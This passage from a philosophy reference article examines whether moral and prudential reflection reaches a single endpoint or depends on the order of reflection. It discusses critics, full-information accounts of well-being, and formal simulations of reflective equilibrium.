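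How well the reply works also depends on why the two people diverged. If Oona meets a utilitarian who knows an argument about determinism that she has missed, she had not yet reached an endpoint of wide reflection, and she should reconsider. But if she has already examined the utilitarian system and judged it exactly as good as her own, meeting someone who holds it tells her very little. Kauppinen and Hirvelä expect some disagreements to remain even among people who know each other's views and try to reconcile them as far as seems reasonable.

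When people come to agree, they may simply have conformed. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article warns that people may say they agree even though their beliefs do not cohere. Suppose Maria is the only member of a hospital committee who thinks age should count, and she gives way because seven colleagues disagree. She still believes that fairness compares whole lives, so her new judgement conflicts with her principle and she is no longer in equilibrium. If a colleague had instead convinced her that her principle was wrong, she could have changed her judgement and remained in equilibrium.

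The number of people who disagree with her can still be evidence. Seven colleagues who reached the same view independently give her a better reason to look for a mistake than seven who learned it from the same consultant. But if she would have adopted the majority view on any committee she joined, her conclusion would depend on where she got a job, and the agreement on each committee would be no evidence that reflection leads to a single endpoint.

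## The view that the route of reflection helps to make the endpoint

A pluralist can attribute Maria's dependence on her committee to luck, since several views about age and treatment are defensible and her job determines which one she reaches. A more radical position holds that a view is Maria's considered view only because of the reflection that produced it. If so, the question of what Maria would think on reflection has no answer until someone specifies which reflection.

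Path dependence alone doesn't prove that the route helps to make the endpoint. A hiker who takes the wrong fork and ends up in the wrong village still had a right village to reach. Defending the radical position requires showing both that reflection can lead to different results and that nothing outside the procedure determines which result is correct. Few philosophers defend the position in full, but critics of reflective equilibrium, philosophers of well-being and psychologists have each argued for parts of it.

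### Revisions that depend on order or never stop

Daniel Bonevac's *Reflection without Equilibrium* (2004) challenges the assumption that people who keep revising their beliefs will eventually settle on a stable set. He argues that the result may depend on the order of their revisions, and that the revisions may never end.

Order can matter because each revision changes the conflicts that remain. Someone who gives up a principle no longer has to reconcile it with her other judgements, but the principle she adopts instead may clash with judgements that caused no trouble before. Ten conflicts can be resolved in more than 3.6 million orders, even if each conflict has only one solution. Nobody can try them all, and Beisbart and Brun doubt that philosophers could write general rules for finding the best order. A person also can't survey everything she believes about a subject, so she has to start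 with a selection, and probably nothing determines which one.

People could agree in advance on the order in which to consider test cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal called "directed reflective equilibrium", which sets such an order. If everyone followed the same order, differences in order would no longer explain why they disagreed. But each person's view might still depend on the order, and somebody would have to defend that order against the alternatives.

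Reflection can go round in a loop and never settle. Suppose a doctor is considering three rules for rationing a treatment. She starts with a lottery, then realises that it could favour a man of ninety over a child, so she switches to treating the youngest first. That rule would favour a teenager who could safely wait over a woman of thirty who will die tonight, so she switches to treating the sickest first. Then she notices that a patient who gets worse slowly might never reach the front of the queue. A lottery would at least give him a chance, so she returns to it.

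She could escape by considering all three objections together and deciding how much each one matters, which would give her a ranking of the rules or a tie. This is a good reply to the example, but the method doesn't tell her how much weight to give each objection. New arguments may also arise faster than she can deal with them, since an objection to utilitarianism prompts a new variant, which attracts objections of its own. Bonevac's conclusion requires only that nothing in the method guarantees an end to reflection, so it holds even if some people do finish.

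How much this matters depends partly on what makes a step in reflection count as progress, a question Beisbart and Brun raise but leave open. A step might count because it brings the person closer to equilibrium, or because some kinds of step are improvements in themselves. If the second answer is right, the doctor may learn something from each objection even if she never settles.

### Instructions that leave the adjustment to the person

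McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* (2015), complains that the method gives people too little guidance. He describes its central instruction as telling a person to modify, add or abandon principles and judgements as she deems appropriate on reflection. Two people with the same beliefs could both follow this instruction and still revise them differently, so the starting beliefs and the method don't fully determine the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts McPherson among the critics who worry that such a procedure can't tell people what to believe, or that it gives them an arbitrary answer. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), which models the method on a computer, also attributes different results from the same starting point to the details of how people reconcile principles with cases.

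McPherson suggests that we might want a theory of method in ethics to answer doubts about whether moral inquiry can succeed and to settle disagreements about how to conduct it. Some philosophers trust general principles more than judgements about particular cases, especially bizarre ones. Their approach makes it easier to defend consequentialism and harder to defend complicated rules about which ways of harming people are wrong. Rawls's method gives automatic priority to neither principles nor judgements about cases. If a person has to decide for herself how much to trust each, her verdict on consequentialism may depend on that decision.

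Rawls has a possible defence, because he described reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. A psychologist who describes someone's moral outlook doesn't have to say whether it is correct. McPherson replies that people who ask what justice requires want an answer, and that a description of their own outlook is at best a step towards one. The defence also assumes that the person already has an outlook to describe. If her choices during reflection help to form it, the description is partly a record of those choices.

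Underdetermination does not establish the radical position, because the moral facts might make one result correct even if the method doesn't single it out. Knight points out that these facts could stay the same while people's equilibria change. This reply is weaker when the question is what is good for a particular person. On one popular view, her good depends on what she would want on reflection, and there is no further fact that her reflection could get wrong.

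### Why information should matter

John Stuart Mill suggested that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces modern full-information accounts of well-being to this test. On these accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew what each option would be like. Sidgwick's definition of a person's good, which Rawls followed, is one version, and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended others. Subjectivists who accept such an account think that a person's informed desire for an option makes it good for her, rather than just indicating that it is good.

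David Enoch argued in 2005 that this leaves subjectivists with no reason to care about information. People put fresh batteries in a watch because they want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with flat batteries would be as good as any other. Similarly, Enoch says, it makes sense to improve the conditions in which someone forms her desires if the desires are supposed to track what is good for her, but not if they create it. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value.

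Sobel answers that an informed person responds to the option itself and not to a mistaken picture of it. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has the person cleanse her palate between samples, and varies the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. The tester doesn't have to believe that one flavour is objectively best, because he only wants her to react to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste.

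This reply is convincing for ice cream, where the taster's preferences stay much the same throughout the test. Choosing between whole lives is harder, because living a life changes what a person likes. Sobel himself had raised a version of this problem in 1994, and other philosophers raised related ones.

### The same facts in different forms

In a 1988 article, J. David Velleman criticized Brandt's version of the account. Brandt held that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that different representations affect their desires differently. The instruction to expose someone to the facts therefore doesn't determine what she will want afterwards.

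For example, a patient considering a risky operation might read a table of survival rates, look at photographs of people who recovered, or hear a widower describe the week after his wife's operation failed. All three could be accurate. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help much, because a vivid account of recovery and a vivid account of bereavement favor opposite choices. She could take in all three, but she would have to do so in some order and give each some amount of attention.

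A defender can narrow the problem by pointing out that some differences are only in wording. If the patient notices that "five in a hundred die" and "ninety-five in a hundred survive" describe the same risk, she can ask why only one description frightens her and try to correct her reaction. The table and the widower's story are harder to reconcile. She learns something about grief from his story that the table leaves out, but the story may also lead her to give one death more weight than ninety-five recoveries. She has to decide how much of her new fear comes from understanding and how much from his skill as a storyteller.

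### Two lives in either order

In a 1994 article, Sobel asked whether one mind could hold everything that a full-information account requires. To know what a life would be like, a person seems to need to experience it from the inside, because a written report leaves too much out. But experiencing one life can interfere with experiencing another. Someone who has lived in ten countries cannot move to a village and learn what it is like to have known only that village.

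Suppose Clara, who is twenty, can live forty years as a nurse and forty years as a sailor before choosing between them. After each life she becomes twenty again but keeps her memories and habits. If she nurses first, she learns to read fear in people's faces and comes to depend on being needed. When she then goes to sea, she finds the long watches empty and feels, even after a good day's sailing, that she has helped nobody, so she chooses nursing.

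Now suppose she goes to sea first. She learns to enjoy silence and to trust her own judgement about the weather. When she starts nursing, the ward seems crowded and noisy, and she resents having to ask a doctor's permission for things she knows how to do. She chooses the sea. In both cases she has spent forty years in each life and knows what each involves, but she came to the second life with habits she had formed in the first.

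The outcome would be different if her second life replaced the habits from her first, or if she disliked nursing whenever she tried it. Order may not matter for her. But a full-information account needs a reason either to expect that order won't matter for anyone or to prefer one order.

In 1995, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each argued that so much information, and the order in which it comes, can change the person who is supposed to judge. Rosati also stressed that people appreciate a life through their own traits and concerns. The traits that let Clara enjoy solitude at sea may prevent her from seeing what other people find in a busy ward, so she may be unable to appreciate both lives fully from a single point of view. If she acquired enough new traits to do so, twenty-year-old Clara could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should decide what is good for her.

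The best reply is to give Clara amnesia between the two lives. She nurses for forty years, forgets it, goes to sea, and then regains both sets of memories. This answers the objection about interference, because neither life can affect how she experiences the other. It also lets her experience a life that depends on not knowing the alternatives.

The difficulty returns when she compares the two lives, because she must have some temperament when she does so. If she has the nurse's, she will remember having been happy alone on deck but find it hard to see why. If she has the sailor's, she will have the same trouble understanding her happiness as a nurse. If she gets back the temperament she had at twenty, both kinds of happiness may seem foreign. If she has a mixture of temperaments, we would still have to decide which mixture. The amnesia removes the effect of order on her experiences, but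 it does not settle which temperament she should judge them with.

One could also test Clara in both orders, as Sobel's ice cream tester might. If she chose nursing both times, the result would be reassuring. If her choices differed, we would know there was an order effect, but not which choice to follow.

Railton's version of the account partly answers Rosati's question about the stranger, because it appeals to what informed Clara would want for uninformed Clara. Informed Clara can recommend nursing without wanting to be a nurse herself. But she still has to decide which features of a life matter most for her younger self, and her answer may depend on which of the two routes she took.

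These objections are strongest when both lives are attractive and each changes the person a great deal. By contrast, Clara would probably reject forty years in prison whichever life she experienced first.

### Carlsmith on choosing an idealised self

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a more general worry about the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. This view had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value. He worries that people can specify the idealisation in many ways, and that there may be no fact about which way is right.

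He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written the goal of making paperclips into a particular part of its code. An engineer could make the robot cleverer and then check that the goal had stayed the same. Human desires, judgements and commitments are a tangle, and the idealisation is supposed to make them coherent. On this view, a person's true values are whatever the idealisation produces, so nobody can test it by checking whether it has preserved them.

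Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. An idealised version of her that had read the book would be an egoist and think the book had opened her eyes, while one that had avoided it would still be an altruist and think the book was a kind of brainwashing. The altruist can predict both results perfectly and still not know which version to trust.

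Complete knowledge would not tell the altruist how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, although the most natural answer is that her idealised self should know everything, including what the book says. Carlsmith argues that if knowing some of the facts cannot settle such conflicts, knowing all of them won't either. The altruist may also reach different values depending on what she learns first.

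She might instead rely on her own attitudes and use the kind of reflection she endorses. But these attitudes may conflict too, and the procedure she prefers may depend on the weather, her breakfast or the books she has read. Carlsmith also asks why her opinions about procedures should override everything else she cares about. If her preferred procedure would make her stop caring about her friends, she could take that as a reason to abandon it.

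Asking which procedure the altruist would choose if she were idealised is circular, like asking a group to pick the best voting system by using the best voting system. Requiring her idealised self to approve of the procedure that created it excludes very little, since successful brainwashing could produce the same approval. Adding checks doesn't end the difficulty either. If ten copies of her could think for a thousand years and review each other's reasoning, a hundred copies could think for longer and review the reviews.

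Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose which idealised selves to listen to, and that they do so throughout reflection, not just once all the information is in. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, even if every form of idealisation led to it. In his view, idealised selves are advisers, and their advice doesn't bind anyone who hasn't decided to defer to it.

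A choice with no standard behind it may seem arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply to this worry, though he thinks such choices differ from picking one of two identical items, because the chooser isn't indifferent. He also accepts that the indeterminacy may be limited. Few of a person's plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either could still be a mistake. Where those selves disagree, letting them vote would help only if the person had already chosen a voting rule.

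A person could also idealise herself in small steps. She might trust herself more after a night's sleep, and then trust her rested self to decide what to read next. Carlsmith finds this reasonable, and it avoids giving authority to a mind she would barely recognise. But even a small step requires a judgement about what counts as an improvement, and many small steps can take her far from where she started.

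His argument is therefore most persuasive for people whose attitudes towards reflection are unsettled or in conflict, but it does not prove that everyone's attitudes are like this. He allows that many procedures might lead to the same conclusions, in which case the choice between them would matter much less.

### Preferences constructed by the question

Psychologists reached a related conclusion from experiments on simple gambles. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of bets with similar average returns. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a small win, such as a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the other a lower chance of a larger win, such as an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Many people chose the first bet when asked which they would rather play, but demanded a higher price to sell the second.

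Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed these preference reversals to differences in how people answer the two questions. A price is an amount of money, and people setting one tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the chance of losing. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the chance of winning. If people simply reported how much they already liked each bet, both questions should have produced the same ranking.

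Slovic later developed this into a general theory in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). It holds that people often have no existing preference to report, so they construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. The theory allows that people sometimes just remember what they like, as someone who has drunk coffee every morning for years can. Construction matters more when the options are unfamiliar or when people have to trade off goods they have never compared.

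On this theory, Plott's practised bidders may have acquired a habit rather than discovered a preference. Consistent bids wouldn't show which of these happened, since in later experiments people's valuations were coherent with one another even though an irrelevant number had influenced them.

The experiments mostly record first responses, so by themselves they are weak evidence about considered preferences. Someone who learns that she chose one bet but put a higher price on the other may think again and settle on an answer she would defend. Even if people construct their preferences, careful people might construct the same one by every route. But the theory makes it risky to assume that reflection removes the question's influence and reveals an answer that was already there. A patient who has never thought about ventilators may form her first opinion while a nurse is helping her with a living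 will. The nurse has to decide whether to ask first about staying alive or about being unable to speak, and that order may affect the opinion the patient forms.

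## Does the method guarantee a single result? Formal models and simulations

The nurse can ask her two questions in only one order, so she never finds out what the patient would have said in the other order. With a computer model of reflection, a modeller can start the same imaginary person from the same judgements thousands of times, vary the person's choices along the way, and count the different endpoints. But the modeller first has to replace an instruction such as "revise whatever you see fit" with exact rules, and the results hold only for those rules.

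### Scoring judgements and principles

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) propose rules that several later studies have used. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences, each with its negation, and a list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways, and she may have no view on some sentences. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from those principles.

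The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three qualities. *Account* is the fit between the two. The model adds up penalties of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person hasn't accepted. It then divides the total by the number of sentences in the topic (not counting negations), squares the result and subtracts the square from 1.

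*Faithfulness* is the fit between the person's current commitments and her initial ones. The formula is the same, except that the only penalty is 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped or now denies, so new commitments are not penalized.

*Systematicity* is higher for theories with few principles and many implications. The model takes the number of principles minus one, divides this by the number of sentences in the theory's content, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Any theory with a single principle therefore gets the maximum score of 1.

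The overall score, Z, is a weighted sum:

Z = (*a* × account) + (*s* × systematicity) + (*f* × faithfulness)

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. They determine how much fit a person should give up for a simpler theory, and how many of her original judgements she should give up for a better fit. Informal descriptions of the method usually leave this open.

Reflection alternates between two steps. The person first holds her commitments fixed and adopts whichever theory gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and adopts whichever commitments give the highest Z. She stops when neither step changes anything. Because she changes only one side at a time, she may stop at one combination of theory and commitments even though another has a higher Z. Beisbart and colleagues call a combination a "full" equilibrium only if no other has a higher Z and the commitments match the theory's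 content exactly. Rawls used "full" reflective equilibrium differently, for an equilibrium that concerned a whole society.

### A trolley problem in four sentences

Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, uses this model to study how theoretical virtues such as simplicity guide reflection. In related work, he illustrates it with four sentences from a reconstruction of an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson:

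1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and the negation of sentence 2. Suppose Ruth begins by accepting 1, 2 and 3 and has no view on 4. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. With these weights, some of the theories Ruth could adopt score as follows:

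| Principles | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.903 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 1 | 1 | 0.863 |

In the top row, sentence 4 contradicts Ruth's judgement about the bystander at the switch, which adds a penalty of 1. She also hasn't yet accepted sentence 4 itself, which adds 0.3. Dividing the total of 1.3 by four sentences gives 0.325. The square of that is about 0.106, so account is 0.894. No other theory gives a higher Z, and Ruth adopts sentence 4 as her only principle.

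She then reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts sentence 4 but still thinks the bystander may divert the trolley, Z is 0.966. If she gives up that judgement and denies sentence 2, account rises to 1, faithfulness falls to 0.938 and Z reaches 0.994, so she chooses this option. Reconsidering the theory changes nothing, and Ruth has reached a full equilibrium. Thomson also concluded in 2008 that the bystander may not divert the trolley, though most people who consider the case disagree.

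Ruth could have kept all three of her original judgements and rejected sentence 4. That position is also coherent, and it is perfectly faithful to her starting judgements, but it needs three principles to cover four sentences. Its Z is 0.913, and it would score higher than the other position only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. Ruth therefore gives up a judgement about killing because of how much the modeller values simplicity. The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, so it ignores how sure she was of that judgement and would give Rawls's provisional fixed points no special protection.

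### Why the process stops and where it can fork

Beisbart and colleagues prove that their process always ends. The rules let Ruth change her theory or her commitments only if the change raises her score, Z, so she can never return to an earlier position, which would have a lower score. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many positions, so she must eventually stop.

This rules out a loop like the doctor's, which led from a lottery through two other rules and back. Each rule in the loop would have to score higher than the one before, so the lottery would have to score higher than itself. But the proof assumes that she has one fixed way of scoring the rules and that no new arguments arrive. It therefore doesn't answer Bonevac's doubts about whether reflection ends, which came largely from new arguments.

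A process that always ends may still have more than one possible end point. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a topic has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. Someone who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 wants one principle that covers all five, but sentences 1 and 2 each cover only three and contradict each other.

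At the first step, two theories tie for the highest score. One consists of sentences 2 and 3, the other of sentences 1 and 7, and the program picks one at random. If it picks sentences 2 and 3, the person later drops sentence 3 to simplify her theory and ends with sentence 2 and everything it implies. The same topic and starting point also allow a full equilibrium built on sentence 1. The two endpoints agree only about sentence 5 and contradict each other about four of the others. If she had started by denying sentence 6 instead of accepting it, there would have been no tie, and she would have ended with sentence 1.

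Random tie-breaking is the only form of path dependence in this model. At each step, the person compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, so she never considers one case or argument before another, and Maria's problem with the argument she heard on Monday can't arise. This strongly favours a single endpoint, and any remaining divergence comes from the scores.

### How often the same start gives the same result

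Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated topics to find out how common such forks are. Each topic had seven sentences, five to eight arguments, and two random sets of initial commitments, which made 26,000 set-ups in total. The sentences were symbols with no moral content. Of the 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (about 77%) had only one.

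The 77% figure gives moderate support to convergence within a person. But almost a quarter of the set-ups that reached a full equilibrium had several, even though only ties could make the routes differ. The figure also excludes the set-ups that never reached a full equilibrium, which were nearly half the total. And because Freivogel counts only full equilibria, a set-up with just one may also have routes that end short of full equilibrium.

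Different people converged much less often. In 2,444 pairs of people who considered the same topic from different starting points, each person had exactly one full equilibrium. The two people reached the same equilibrium in 648 of these pairs, or about 27%.

Two people can also agree in part. Drawing on Tersman, Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could consistently hold both. Among pairs in which both people reached a full equilibrium, the share with compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

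Part of this increase comes from people resolving their own contradictions and has little to do with them moving closer together. Many of the random starting points were inconsistent, and an inconsistent set of commitments is incompatible with every other set. Full equilibria are always consistent, so reaching one removes this source of incompatibility. A finer measure, which compares commitments sentence by sentence, showed only a slight rise in agreement.

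About 17% of the pairs of people who began with compatible commitments ended with incompatible ones after reflection. The only theories that covered both people's commitments were complicated, so each person adopted a simpler theory that fitted her own commitments, and the two theories contradicted each other. Their commitments might have stayed compatible if they had cared less about simplicity. Across all the simulations, though, giving systematicity more weight increased compatibility, because it left people fewer theories to choose from.

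Freivogel used more runs to test the charge that anything goes. For each of 30 topics, he started the model from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments. In the median topic, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. This should reassure someone who fears that there are as many endpoints as opinions.

The small size of the topic explains some of the reduction. Seven sentences and their negations allow only fourteen single-principle theories, and all of them get the maximum score for systematicity, so the scoring draws people towards a short list of theories. The 22 endpoints also differed widely. In every topic, each sentence appeared in at least one endpoint and its negation in another. Across all starting points, reflection therefore excluded most complete positions but settled no question. It settled much more from any one starting point, and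 only 8 of 30,879 set-ups had endpoints that together included every sentence and its negation.

A philosopher in the same research group has used simulations to test Rawls's hope that people with different moral outlooks would accept the same political conception of justice. Each simulated society had four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgements and one political conception, and citizens could change only one sentence at a time. Citizens accepted the political conception in about 75% of runs when all four doctrines implied it, but nobody accepted it when none of the doctrines was logically connected to it.

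The simulation appears to support Rawls's assumption that the political conception would need backing from people's moral doctrines, but its citizens began with no political judgements, so only a moral doctrine could give them a reason to accept the conception. A citizen who already thought that everyone should have a vote might accept it for that reason, regardless of her religion's political teachings. The author suggests adding such judgements to the model, along with rival political conceptions, which would probably make agreement harder.

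### Ten people who meet cases one at a time

Outside a simulation, people think about one case, adjust their views and then come across another, rather than comparing all possible theories at once. Baumgaertner and Lassiter model this kind of reflection in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*.

A case in their model is a string of yes-or-no features. In a rationing case, the features might be whether a patient is young, in pain, close to death and responsible for children. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the proportion of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. With four features and a tolerance of a quarter, a principle covers its central case and the four cases that differ from it in one respect. Only some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them.

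Each person starts with a principle and takes the cases one by one. If she has no intuition about a case, or if her intuition agrees with the principle, she files the case as accepted or rejected. If they disagree, she has reached a choice point and can do one of four things:

- ignore the intuition and follow the principle
- put the case aside until later
- change the principle's central case
- make the principle more or less tolerant

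The person reflecting can't change her principle in a way that would reverse an earlier decision. If she puts a case aside, she loses her intuition about it by the time she returns to it. These rules ensure that everyone finishes.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated ten people at a time, who didn't talk to one another. When the ten had little in common, they reached nearly ten different endpoints on average. They agreed much more when they started with the same principle. To come close to full agreement, they also had to have the same habits for resolving conflicts, rank the features of cases in the same order of importance, have intuitions about the same proportion of cases, and encounter the cases in the same order. Having identical intuitions did not guarantee agreement.

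People who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than people who mostly changed the central case, since they had fewer principles to choose from. But if someone who mostly adjusted her tolerance started with a low one and met several cases she felt she should reject, she could narrow her principle until it covered nothing.

The ten people diverged more as they had more intuitions, even though intuitions are a bit like evidence, and people who share more evidence usually disagree less. In this model, an intuition affects a person's principle only by conflicting with it, and every conflict brings another choice, so a few more intuitions give people more chances to diverge. If two people with the same principle both feel that it gives the wrong verdict on a patient of eighty, one may ignore the feeling while the other changes the principle. The next patient may then fit one person's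 principle and not the other's, and neither person can reverse her earlier decisions.

In some runs, the intuitions followed a pattern in which people felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a particular feature, as if they had all noticed the same necessary condition. The pattern made agreement more likely when people had intuitions about very few cases, but it made no visible difference once they had intuitions about more than a tenth of all cases.

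When all ten people have the same principle, intuitions and habits, they are in effect ten runs of one person. Their disagreement is evidence about whether one person would reach the same result each time, and it suggests that small accidents of order and choice can have lasting effects. Each habit was only a strong tendency, so people with the same habits sometimes chose differently, and even this small amount of chance could lead them to disagree.

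The ban on reversing earlier decisions weakens this evidence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach, and that real people should therefore find agreement harder. The ban makes it easier for each person to reach equilibrium, but it also makes early accidents permanent. Without the ban, someone who decided badly about her first patient might reconsider after seeing fifty others, and two people whose views had diverged could then converge again. The model also gives people no reason to look for a simpler principle, although the weight on simplicity made people's views more compatible in Freivogel's simulations. The results show what can happen to people who never reconsider, and many people rarely do, but a defender of reflective equilibrium would say that such people are reflecting badly.

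### Deciding linked questions in sequence

In both models, people diverge partly by chance. The political philosopher Christian List describes a simpler process in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004). Someone considers several logically connected propositions one at a time, and their order alone can determine the outcome. If her earlier decisions imply an answer, she must accept it. Otherwise she follows her own inclination.

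Suppose Maria is inclined to accept each of these propositions when she considers it separately:

- A: Fairness compares whole lives.
- B: If fairness compares whole lives, the hospital should treat younger patients first.
- C: The hospital should not treat younger patients first.

Maria can't consistently accept all three propositions. If she considers A and then B, she accepts both, and they commit her to treating younger patients first, so she has to reject C. If she considers A and then C, she has to reject B and conclude that comparing whole lives does not require priority for the young. If she considers B and then C, she has to reject A. The six possible orders lead to three endpoints, because she always rejects whichever proposition comes last. Each endpoint is consistent, and she follows the rules in every order.

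List proves that order matters in such a process exactly when the person's initial inclinations violate certain conditions of rationality. If Maria's inclinations had been consistent and covered every question, she would have given the same answers in any order. This is only mildly comforting, because people turn to reflective equilibrium when their judgements conflict, and those who already meet the conditions have little need for it.

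Groups can have the problem even if all their members are consistent. On a hospital committee of three, one member might accept A and B and reject C, another might accept A and C and reject B, and the last might accept B and C and reject A. Each proposition then has majority support. If the committee votes on one proposition at a time and treats earlier votes as binding, it is in the same position as Maria, and the chair can determine the outcome by choosing which proposition comes last.

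Maria could avoid the problem by looking at all three propositions together and giving up the one she trusts least, provided she trusts one less than the others. She can't do this in List's process because earlier decisions bind later ones. The process is a fair model of a court that follows precedent, and perhaps of someone who has forgotten why she accepted A, but a careful person with time to reconsider isn't bound in this way.

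### What a single endpoint requires

Allowing people to reconsider brings back the danger that they will never finish, even though it seems like an obvious improvement. A theorem published by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman in 1942 makes this difficulty precise. It is now a standard tool in rewriting theory, which studies procedures that transform an expression step by step. The theorem applies to any process made up of separate steps, although it isn't a result about moral reflection.

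Someone simplifying (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) can work out either bracket first, which gives 5 × (4 + 1) or (2 + 3) × 5. These expressions are different, but both simplify to 5 × 5 and then to 25, so the order does not affect the result.

Newman's lemma states two conditions that together guarantee that each starting point has exactly one endpoint, whatever route someone takes. First, every sequence of steps must eventually stop. Second, whenever two different steps are possible from the same position, it must be possible to reach a common position from both results. The lemma is useful because you can check the second condition by looking at each pair of possible next steps, without comparing complete routes.

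Maria's decisions about A, B and C satisfy the condition about stopping, since she makes only three, but they fail the other condition. Once she has accepted A, she can accept either B or C, and must then reject the other. She can't take back a decision, so the two routes never meet. The seven-sentence example fails in the same way, because the tie leads to two full equilibria and the rules allow no further change from either.

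The condition about stopping matters just as much, because being able to correct each step doesn't guarantee a single endpoint if a person can also go round in circles. Suppose Clara is leaning towards nursing. She can settle on it, or she can have doubts and start leaning towards the sea. From there, she can settle on the sea or swing back. Both paths from each fork can still lead to the same choice, since if she swings towards the sea she can swing back and settle on nursing, and the same is true the other way round. But she may end up settled on either life, or waver for ever.

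The two conditions conflict. Binding decisions ensure that people finish, but prevent diverging routes from meeting again. The routes can meet if people are free to reopen decisions, but then people may never finish. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* describes a similar trade-off, in which the rules that ensure each person reaches an equilibrium make it harder for different people to reach the same one.

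A score such as Z eases the tension, because it lets people reopen any decision while ensuring that they stop. If one combination scored higher than all the others, and people could always find it, there would be only one endpoint. But that endpoint would depend partly on the weights in the score. Someone who thinks that reflection has a single endpoint would have to show why these weights are right, or that any reasonable weights would lead to the same endpoint.

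Newman's lemma also applies only to one starting point at a time. Even if Maria and her brother each have a single endpoint, the lemma does not imply that they have the same one. They would share an endpoint only if some sequence of permitted steps from her starting point and some sequence from his led to a common position.

### How far the results depend on the models

There is little reason to trust the exact percentages from Beisbart and colleagues' model outside the conditions that produced them. In the largest study of the model, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original and three variants on 576,000 set-ups. They found that the results depended heavily on the weights and the size of the topic, among other things, and they draw no general conclusion about which variant performs best.

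Their largest topics had nine sentences, and they warn in their *Summary* that the findings provide no solid basis for predictions about larger ones. The number of possible positions triples with each added sentence. A serious reconstruction of Thomson's article needs about 25 sentences, so the computer would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets of commitments at a single step. Freivogel expects larger topics to produce more ties and therefore more endpoints. He may be right, but people hold some judgements more firmly than others, and a model that included this would have fewer exact ties. Small differences in confidence would then decide between almost equally good positions, so a person's endpoint might depend on how confident she felt that day.

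The choice of weights affects how often people agree. Freivogel chose his by searching for a combination that often led to full equilibria. The main patterns held when he varied the weights somewhat, but full equilibria were fairly rare across the wider range that he and Cacean tried. The exact formulas also matter. The original model squares its penalties for no stated reason, so Freivogel and Cacean tried leaving them unsquared. In those variants, the best positions always fit their theory perfectly if account weighs more than faithfulness, and always keep every initial commitment if faithfulness weighs more. A very small change in the weights can therefore decide whether someone like Ruth gives up a judgement to fit a theory or keeps all her initial judgements.

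The original model also overstates how thoroughly people can search. The technical report's *Introduction* compares the possible positions to the squares of a chessboard. An ideal reasoner sees the whole board, a person in the original model sees one row or column at a time, and a person in the more realistic variants sees only the squares nearby. People with the narrower view are more likely to stop at a position better than its neighbours but worse than one further away, and in larger topics they reached the best position less often. People who have taken different routes also have different neighbouring squares, so order has more opportunity to affect the result in piecemeal reflection than it did in Freivogel's main simulations.

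The simulated people in these models don't talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation would bring their views together much faster, and they point to courts, which reduce disagreement by treating past decisions as precedents. Freivogel, like Elgin and Tersman, expects people to reconsider when they learn what others concluded. But agreement in a model with conversation could also result from conformity. To tell the two apart, a modeller would have to let people exchange arguments in some runs and only verdicts in others.

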